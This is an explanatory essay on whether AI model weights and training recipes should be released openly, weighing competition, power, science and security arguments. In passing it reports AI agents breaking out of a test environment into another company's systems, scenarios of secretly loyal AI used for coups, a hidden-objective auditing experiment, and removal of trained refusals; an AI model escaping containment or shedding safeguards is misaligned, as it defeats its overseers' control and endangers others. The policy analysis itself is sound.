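Other developers can also learn a great deal from a report alone. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active, which the company trained on 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The main pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. The company used no distillation from other firms' models and no synthetic text in pretraining. It reports a score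 of 97.0% on AIME 2025.

The abstract and introduction present the report as sharing "technical details and learnings", and neither mentions releasing the weights. People who have only the report cannot run or fine-tune the model, but they can learn things they could not learn from the weights, including which designs Microsoft rejected and how it decided.

For each proposed change, Microsoft trained a series of models of increasing size, because improvements that help a small model often fade in a large one. It then calculated how much more training the old design would need to match the new one. In one test, putting mixture-of-experts layers at every level, instead of every second level, was 94% as efficient when measured in operations, but only 73% as efficient when measured in time on Microsoft's own chips. An outsider could tell from the final weights which design Microsoft chose, but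 not that the reason was mostly speed.

The example also shows a limit of recipes, because a laboratory with different chips might get a different answer and would have to repeat the test. The laboratory also could not rebuild the training data from the report. Microsoft describes the sources and how it filtered them, but the data includes licensed text and the company did all the processing itself.

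### What neither weights nor recipe supply

Hardware is the most obvious missing ingredient, even for people who only want to run a model. Consider one with 744 billion weights, which is between Reflection's Beam and Meta's Muse Spark Open in size. At one byte per weight:

744 billion weights × 1 byte = 744 gigabytes

Ten 80-gigabyte chips could hold the file, with only 56 gigabytes left for working memory, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. A mixture-of-experts model still needs all its weights in memory, because different tokens use different weights. DeepSeek's example for running the slightly smaller R1 uses sixteen H800s. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to 372 gigabytes, which fits on five chips, but usually lowers quality somewhat.

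Training requires much more computing power. The American start-up Arcee AI pretrained its open-weight reasoning model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips and used 1,152 H100s for the later stages, according to *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026). Even someone with every file from Olmo 3 would need well over a million chip-hours to repeat the training of its 32-billion-weight model.

Developers also need experience, which is harder to buy. Ai2 found that the theory of reinforcement learning for language models is still too weak to predict good settings, so developers have to search for them again with each new base model. For the fine-tuning stage alone, it ran four candidate settings in parallel for 36 hours, each on 256 chips. A large run also needs engineers who can keep it going when machines fail. DeepSeek's system for reinforcement learning has separate parts for writing answers, scoring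 them and updating the weights, and has to move huge models in and out of memory between steps. A team working from a paper's description of such a system still has to build it.

A release also leaves out what a developer gains by running a service. Arcee put a preview of its model online in January 2026, and within two months it had processed 3.37 trillion tokens through the marketplace OpenRouter. Atkins says users' feedback helped shape the final version. Developers of closed models get such feedback continually. They can also run filters around their models, which people who download weights have to set up themselves.

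The table sets out what each part of a release allows, assuming that the user has the necessary hardware and skill.

| Component | Run | Adapt | Inspect | Reproduce | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes, with software to run them | Yes, by fine-tuning | The model's behaviour and internal workings | Exact copies only | Build on the finished model |
| Technical report | No | Guides the choice of method and settings | The developer's account of its choices | In outline, with gaps to fill | Apply the methods to other models |
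| Training code | No | Yes, together with weights | The exact algorithm and settings | Yes, together with the data | Change the algorithm and compare results |
| Training data | No | Reuse or filter the examples | What the model read, including leaked test questions | Yes, together with the code | Change the mix and retrain |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Earlier versions of the model | Restart from before a chosen stage | When an ability appeared | Check a new run against the original | Try a different later stage without repeating the earlier ones |

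## The case for open release

In an October 2026 lecture, Lambert contrasts the free software movement of the 1980s, which held that people have a right to control the programs they run, with the open-source movement of the late 1990s, which held that sharing code produces better software. Supporters of open AI models make both kinds of argument. Some think it wrong in principle for anyone to control such a powerful technology. Most argue from the consequences for prices, political power, science and security.

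The case for open release drew its widest support in July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, when the American government was considering sanctions against Chinese developers. Twenty-five companies and organisations initially signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign, and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights.

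### Competition

Mark Zuckerberg made the commercial argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that Meta published with its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. Meta reaches most of its users through phones, and he complained that its services were "constrained by what Apple will let us build on their platforms". He called this experience a major reason for backing open AI, as Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'...*. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor for AI models as it already did for phones.

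The argument runs as follows:

1. Many businesses will come to depend on highly capable AI models.
2. If only a few firms supply them, those firms can raise prices, change the terms or drop a customer.
3. Anyone can run and alter an open-weight model, so many firms can offer it, and an unhappy customer can change hosts or run it in-house.
4. Therefore, once an open-weight model is nearly as good as the best closed one, no firm can set prices or terms alone.

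Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, likewise says in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that the industry needs competition, not consolidation. The signatories of the July letter expect customers to use expensive frontier models only for hard problems and cheaper, specialised ones for the rest. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, doubts that closed developers would suffer. He argues in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that free models introduce more people to AI, and that many of them will then pay for a more convenient or reliable closed service.

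The usual explanation for why a company gives away a model that was expensive to train is that it sells a complement, a product people use with the model, as they use ink with printers. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of its complements. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in 2002 that smart companies therefore try to make their products' complements cheap and interchangeable, and Lambert lists this among the motives for open release.

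Suppose a hospital will pay up to $100 a day for an AI system, which needs both a model and computing power. If the model's owner charges $60, computing suppliers can charge at most $40. If the model is free, they can charge up to $100. They can also sell to a second hospital that has only $50 a day to spend and could not have afforded the $60 model.

Nvidia is the clearest example. "Free AI should be great for chips," Huang told Axios. Meta earns its money from advertising and needs models for its own apps. Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving Llama away cost Meta little revenue. Outsiders' improvements might also make the model better and cheaper for Meta. He pointed to Meta's earlier decision to publish its server and data-centre designs, which suppliers adopted as a standard, saving the company billions of dollars. The theory fits Moonshot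 and Z.ai less well, since they sell access to the models they give away.

A company's commercial interest in open release doesn't make its arguments wrong, but a developer that publishes for commercial reasons may stop when publishing no longer benefits its business. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took Zuckerberg's more cautious letter of July 2025 as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

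The competition argument holds only if open models stay close enough to the best closed ones that customers would switch, and somebody keeps paying to train new ones. Hosts also need chips at competitive prices, because free weights don't restrain a company that dominates the hardware supply. The licence matters too, because it can give the developer a say over the firms best placed to undercut it. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open both require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold.

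### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries that a handful of private companies will decide who may work at the frontier in the name of safety. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but calls the instinct to centralise access one of the field's least examined assumptions.

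The most detailed account of what could go wrong is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or talk to the press. A head of state who replaced them with AI systems trained to obey one person would no longer need that cooperation. The head of an AI company could secretly build such loyalty into systems that the government later bought. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

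Supporters of open release build on this roughly as follows:

1. AI that outperforms top human experts would give whoever controls it a huge advantage in seizing and keeping power.
2. Rising costs, automated AI research or a government takeover may leave that control with a few executives or officials.
3. Laws and company rules may not restrain people who hold such an advantage.
4. If many others had comparable AI, they could keep one another in check.
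5. Therefore society should spread access to advanced AI widely, and publishing weights is the surest way, since nobody can take them back.

Davidson and colleagues accept most of the premises of the case for open release but not its conclusion. They agree that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. But they would keep military capabilities under the oversight of several government bodies, and would give hacking capabilities first to people who secure critical systems. They would usually share strategic advice widely. Companies could do all of this through closed services, without publishing weights.

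One of the paper's proposals counts against open release. It would have developers stop insiders from using versions of a model that lack guardrails, and log what people do with the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the guardrails away and keep no logs. A supporter of open release could reply that an ability everyone has gives nobody exclusive control. The paper therefore supports having several independent holders of advanced AI, but whether the general public should be among them depends on the capability.

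Seger's position is also mixed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, argued that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, and looked for other ways to distribute control.

There is also the question of how much power a copy of the weights confers. Davidson and colleagues use a forecast that the largest AI company in 2030 will have about 10²³ operations per second, the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the number of human-equivalent workers the company can run is:

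10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million, up to 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

A university with the same weights and 1,000 such chips could run one hundred-thousandth as many, or between ten and 100,000. Zuckerberg argues in his letter that this inequality is a safeguard, since governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors if everyone has similar models. That does little to reassure people who fear those governments and institutions.

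Timing also matters. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Progress would then be nine times as fast, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag behind the public frontier would equal about 19 months of progress at recent rates.

The argument from power holds only if open models stay close to what the leading companies use in private and independent groups have enough hardware to run them at scale. It also assumes that wide access would restrain more people trying to seize power than it would help. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and instead proposes a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with the companies.

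### Science

Scientists accept a claim when other people can check it. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model only as far as their access allows, and a closed developer controls that access. Supporters conclude that at least some capable models must be open if AI is to be a science and the public is to rely on statements about its safety.

How much openness researchers need depends on the claim they want to check. An outsider can repeat a benchmark through an ordinary service, but the developer may change or withdraw the model before anyone else tries. Researchers who have the weights can keep a fixed copy and examine its internals. Tse and colleagues note that direct access to the weights is necessary for some research on how models represent information and some on making them behave as intended. Testers can also attack an open model with the same tools real attackers would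 use. Researchers may need the training data too if they want to explain a model's behavior, as the dispute over Qwen's mathematics scores showed.

In support of this, Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded.

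Supporters' second scientific argument is that open release lets more people work on AI research. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the ATOM Project's founding text, published by Interconnects in August 2025, Lambert argues that closed laboratories spend most of their resources on the next model, whereas a wider community can pursue ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results. Lambert's main example is Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Delangue similarly credited AI's progress to open research and free tools such as PyTorch when addressing a US House of Representatives committee in June 2023, VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming" in a quotation collected by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

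A critic can answer that a company could let chosen auditors inspect a closed model in private, as in the hidden-objective experiment. Supporters object to letting the company choose. Reflection AI argues that critical decisions about safety should not rest with a few closed laboratories. A company that selects its own auditors can also limit what they examine and publish, so the argument for public access is strongest where outsiders have reason to distrust the developer.

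The scientific argument is weaker for releasing the most capable models. Scientists can already do much of their research with Olmo 3, which is not near the frontier. To justify releasing a far stronger model, supporters have to show that important behaviour appears only in stronger models, or that findings from small models do not carry over to them. If findings do not carry over, complete knowledge of Olmo may also reveal little about Claude. Researchers would then need openness from the leading closed companies, which have not offered it.

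### Defence and independence

The security argument for open release is that defenders should have strong models on their own machines. Supporters expect attackers to use capable AI whatever the rules are, so defenders, including the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, need comparable models to find flaws first. A closed provider may refuse to help, because a request to analyse an attack can look like a request to plan one. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for this reason while investigating a break-in. When Z.ai announced a later model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". In the same announcement, it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and conceded that it could not control what people did with released weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

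Countries and businesses have a similar worry about dependence. Hrant Kostanyan, who leads AI governance at Reflection AI, compares closed models to rented property in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Customers can lose access to a closed model, but if they have the weights they can keep a working copy indefinitely. Huang adds that a world relying on one model would have "one single point of attack, one single source of failure".

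Mozilla gives examples of users the market neglects. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. Neither use requires a frontier model, so these cases support open AI in general more than they support releasing the strongest systems.

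Nobody can remotely switch off or alter a downloaded model if its owner runs it without a connection to the developer. But the owner still depends on chips, which may come from a foreign supplier, so a country could end up exchanging dependence on OpenAI for dependence on Nvidia. A saved copy also goes out of date, and somebody has to produce its successor.

The argument about defence is harder to support because it assumes that release helps defenders more than attackers, who get the same model on the same day. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and persuade everyone to install the fix, and attackers can still exploit any machine that hasn't been updated. Supporters also have to explain why vetted access would not be enough. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 while it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. The argument also applies most naturally to software,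 where finding a flaw is the first step towards repairing it, and less to biology, where a model that could help design a dangerous virus would not by itself give hospitals a vaccine.

### Weights, recipes or an American model

Supporters disagree about what developers should publish. The signatories of Nvidia's letter ask the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to invest in shared datasets and computing for researchers, but they don't ask companies to publish their own training data. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, which matters to developers who train on the outputs of closed models. Huang doesn't want every model to be open either. "It's proprietary and open," he said at an Nvidia conference, according to Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. He urged Anthropic to make its restricted cyber model, Claude Mythos, available to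 everyone as a service, not as an open model.

People who care mainly about science tend to want the whole training recipe released. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for truly open-source models "for science and society". Releasing only the weights satisfies most of the competition argument for openness, but only part of the scientific one.

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, combines the scientific case for open release with a national one. Lambert first called it the "American DeepSeek Project". In its founding text, he counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one, and Meta was the only regular American contender. He recommended that the United States maintain at least one laboratory, preferably several, training open models on 10,000 or more leading chips. He wanted results within six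 to twelve months, in sizes from models that run on a phone to ones with more than 600 billion weights. He warned against dividing the money among many small projects, because none would have enough chips in one place. He wrote that the best releases would be fully open and permissively licensed.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. In October 2026, Reflection's Beam partly met the appeal for open American models. It is American and permissively licensed, but not fully open.

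Others also want the United States to lead in open models but do not insist on releasing training recipes. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the country to develop safer open-weight models so that the world does not have to build on China's. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, warns that US rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models.

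Unlike the other arguments, this national one assumes that a model's origin still matters after someone has downloaded it. Lambert gives several reasons to think so, including fears of hidden back doors, insecure generated code and political censorship. He also argues that whoever builds the models researchers study gains their attention and the influence that comes with it. Huang is less worried. He says companies can customise Chinese models and run them in sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach. A sandbox can keep a model from sending data to Beijing, but not from writing subtly insecure code that someone later uses elsewhere. Still, a downloaded Chinese model can compete with OpenAI on price as well as an American one can, and Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use such models.

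## The case against releasing the most capable models

### OpenAI's turn from open to closed

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's founders had promised to share their research, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. He pointed Musk to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

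Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarised the essay in an email to colleagues. The essay concerns a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes far more capable within a very short time. Sutskever wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email as evidence that he had known its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI.

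OpenAI first withheld a language model on safety grounds in February 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, then released larger versions in stages while outside researchers looked for misuse. The full model came out in November, when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young computer scientists from Brown University had already trained and released their own version. Withholding the weights while publishing the method had delayed public access to a full-size version by about six months.

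When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the training data and method as well as the weights. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever said of the company's earlier openness, in an interview with The Verge reproduced on downes.ca. He argued that open-sourcing AGI was a bad idea if it was going to be extremely potent, and that this would be obvious to everyone in a few years. But in January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked Altman about publishing weights, and he answered that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" (Willison, 2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the matter was not their highest priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss six months later but kept its flagship models closed.

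### How the argument works

Most critics today are more concerned about releasing weights than about open science in general. Their first argument is that nobody can recall a downloaded model. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability after launch, it can take the model offline. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Customers lost a product they relied on, but the same order could not have removed an open-weight model from anyone's disk.

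Developers do misjudge their own models, and that is when being able to reverse a decision matters most. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. OpenAI could respond by tightening its requirements, whereas a developer that makes the same mistake about published weights can only warn people.

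Releasing a model also ends the provider's control over how people use it. Anthropic runs automated systems that screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can close accounts. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai built similar protection for GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring protect only copies whose operators switch them on. When a closed provider learns of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, it can fix the problem for every user at once. An open developer can publish a corrected model, but attackers can keep using the old one.

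The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which a user can train out. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, called stripping these guardrails "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). If Lee is right, once a released model can help cause a catastrophe, the main limit on the harm is how many people want to cause one.

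A simple formula makes the reasoning clearer:

expected attacks = users × share who want to cause mass harm × chance of success with the model's help × share the provider fails to stop

Suppose a million people can use a model, one in 100,000 of them wants to cause mass harm, and each of those people would succeed one time in ten. If the provider stops 98% of them, the expected number of attacks is:

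1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02

After release, no provider can stop attackers, so the last factor becomes 1 and the expected number of attacks rises to one. These numbers are invented, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on the last one, which reflects how well closed companies' safeguards work. If the provider stopped only half the attackers, release would only double the risk.

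According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert objects that critics wrongly assume a download is enough to reproduce a model's real-world effectiveness, when users also need computing power and tools. Users do need both, but that may not exclude many serious attackers. GLM-5.3 would run on about twelve 80-gigabyte chips, which would cost $24 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. An organised criminal group could easily afford that, although running thousands of copies would cost far more.

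### Why critics worry more as models improve

Most people who would like to cause a catastrophe lack the skill, and a weak model gives them little beyond what textbooks and search engines already offer. A stronger model can do more of the difficult work itself, so more of the people who want to cause great harm become able to. Critics can therefore accept nearly every open release to date and still oppose a future one.

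The harm from each attack may also grow faster than anyone's ability to prevent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of biology in a statement the company published in July 2026. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

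Developers can't always foresee which abilities a stronger model will have, so they may release a model without noticing an ability that would have led them to withhold it. Z.ai set out to make GLM-5.3 better at finding software flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Open models also reach each new level soon after closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.3, a later open model, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Critics infer that a dangerous ability found in a closed model today will probably be free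 to download within a year.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay that Hassabis sent to Musk, now finds some comfort in the same delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he calls himself neutral about open weights and argues that they add little to the risk of an AI takeover. He reasons that if the closed companies learn to make their systems safe, those systems will have about six months to prepare for a dangerous open one. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but if Amodei is right about biology, it is far too short to prepare for an engineered virus.

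### What a published recipe could add

In 2016, Sutskever warned about sharing the science. A training recipe shows other people how to make more models, including ones the original developer would have refused to build.

Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's gains in coding and agentic work entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, without changing the design or pretraining a new model. It had the model practise in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, many of them built by AI agents. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle anyone with the same method, practice tasks and enough chips could have produced a similar hacking ability without waiting for Z.ai's safety checks or training the new model to refuse anything. Z.ai made this harder by keeping the training data specific to GLM-5.3 private, but a complete recipe would have included that data.

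A recipe can also stay useful after the model it produced is out of date. People could apply it to the next strong base model, even if that model's developer chose not to train it to hack. Publishing everything might also undermine data filtering as a safeguard. If a developer removes dangerous virology papers from its training data, the published filtering code shows others what to put back.

However, following a recipe usually takes more hardware and expertise than running a finished model, so it helps fewer people. How much more depends on the stage of training. Few groups could repeat Olmo 3's pretraining, but many could afford fine-tuning on the scale of the s1 project. Recipes therefore probably add the most risk when they cover the cheap, late stages of training. This is an inference from how training works, not from any recorded misuse.

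### Which premises are empirical

That nobody can recall copies on private disks needs no experiment. Most of the other premises are claims about the world that evidence could support or undermine:

- Attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards from a capable open model.
- Closed providers stop most of the serious misuse that they face.
- The model makes an attack much more likely to succeed than existing tools and already released models do.
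- Attackers gain more from wide access than defenders do.
- Some people would cause mass harm if they could, and lack of ability is what stops them.

So far, there is little evidence about actual harm. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert could find no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. That counts somewhat against predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month or so is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a major break-in. The lack of known hacking attacks is also weak evidence about biological risks, where the worry is about rare events.

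The case against release also rests on a value judgement about how much benefit justifies a small chance of a very large disaster. People could agree on every probability and still disagree about that.

### Who makes the argument, and what they ask for

Seger and colleagues made the academic version of the argument in a 2023 paper that questioned the comparison with open-source software. When outsiders find a bug in a program, its maintainers can write a fix and send it to users, but there may be no such fix for a model that gives good advice on building a weapon. Instead of open release, Seger and colleagues proposed giving researchers controlled access, releasing models in stages, and sharing the profits from AI and decisions about it more widely.

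Amodei's position is narrower than his opponents often suggest. He published his statement after reports that US officials might stop American businesses from using Chinese open models, and he opposes such a ban. He points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American companies, so a ban would protect his industry from competition without stopping attackers. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

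Amodei most fears an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States. Open release has little bearing on that risk, since the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in these areas, whether or not they come from China. He proposes tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

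Amodei wants to use tests to determine whether open models pose extra risk, but his statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. If no safeguard survives release, a strict test could amount to a ban on releasing the most capable open models. He also concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included China.

In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. They contrast its release with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave only to trusted defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

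Some critics think Amodei doesn't go far enough. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, argues that the guardrails he relies on for closed models do little for open ones, because users can remove them and many developers include few to begin with. Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without substantial progress on standards for release, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", but also holds that openness and safety are compatible.

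Brockman shares the worry but concludes that companies should use the time before strong open models arrive to secure their systems. In the only paragraph on open weights in his August 2026 post, he warned that a model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page without naming the model. He did not ask anyone to stop the release. Most of the post advises companies to let AI agents search their systems for flaws and fix them before attackers find them. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, by writing more secure code and proving mathematically that programs are safe.

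Critics concerned with national security care where a model comes from. In *Red Lines* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Daniel Remler argues that Chinese models threaten the United States in two ways: the Communist Party can use them directly, and their worldwide spread creates dependence on China. Open release and low prices drive that spread, which can carry party ideology and security weaknesses into foreign systems even if Beijing does nothing further. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions, which endangers honest users whose agents an attacker might hijack.

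An American open-weight model would address much of Remler's complaint but not Amodei's worry about misuse. Remler doesn't propose a ban either. He wants the US government to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, issue security alerts, run classified tests and share its findings with allies. Anyone who wants the weights may already have them by the time the assessment appears. His measures would help people decide whether to use a model, but would do little to stop an attacker who had already decided to use it.

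### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, and free alternatives threaten those sales. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI's history gives these critics some support. In his email, Sutskever treated openness partly as a recruiting tool. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* reports that he said staying ahead of competitors was at first the main reason for keeping GPT-4 closed.

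Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". The tests he wants would apply to Claude too, and he would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. Anthropic also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models "are not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework to test new models. The company had not explained how its framework would treat open release. OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's letter a few days later, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline.

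These replies don't remove the conflict of interest, because chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors even without a ban on open weights. But supporters of open release, such as Nvidia, have interests too, and Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

A company's motives are a reason to check its evidence, especially when outsiders can't repeat its tests. Because GLM-5.3 was released openly, anyone with the hardware can test it, which helps critics of open release support their claims. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it and published its own assessment twelve days before Anthropic's. The case against release also depends on Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its closed models work, which is harder for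 outsiders to check.

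## The case for deciding model by model

Some researchers think there is no general answer to whether AI models should be open. The arguments for and against release apply very differently to a model that writes advertisements and one that can break into a power company's computers. These researchers want someone to examine each model and decide, based on the evidence, whether to release it. They disagree about what to measure and what to do when the evidence is unclear.

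### Marginal risk, step by step

The best-known method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An open model that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same description.

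The method is based on threat modelling in computer security and examines each kind of misuse separately. Its six steps would work as follows for spear phishing, in which criminals send personalised emails to trick people into handing over money or passwords:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, it is a small gang with little technical skill that picks its targets and has a model write the emails.
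2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals already send such emails without open models, so the assessor needs to know how many people fall for them and how much they lose.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. It isn't enough to show that the model writes convincing emails. The assessor has to show that more of them get past the filters, or that the gang can send so many more that it finds more victims.
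5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, for example by using AI to detect the emails.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the assumption that writing the emails is what limits the gang.

Some invented numbers show why the comparison matters. Suppose the gang can write 1,000 emails a month by hand, filters stop 90% of them, and 2% of the people who receive one lose money:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2 victims a month

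With the new model, the gang sends 10,000 emails a month and finds 20 victims, 18 more than without it. But if an older open model let the gang send 9,000 emails, the gang was already finding 18 victims, and the new model adds only two. If email services then improve their filters to stop 99% of the emails, the gang is back to two victims a month.

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of phishing described the threat clearly but did not analyse how well existing filters work or whether open models could help criminals get past them. Without that analysis, the study can't show by itself that open models add to the risk, though the omission doesn't make it wrong.

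The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, because non-experts can use fine-tuned versions to make sexualised images of real people, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look less likely to hold in late 2026.

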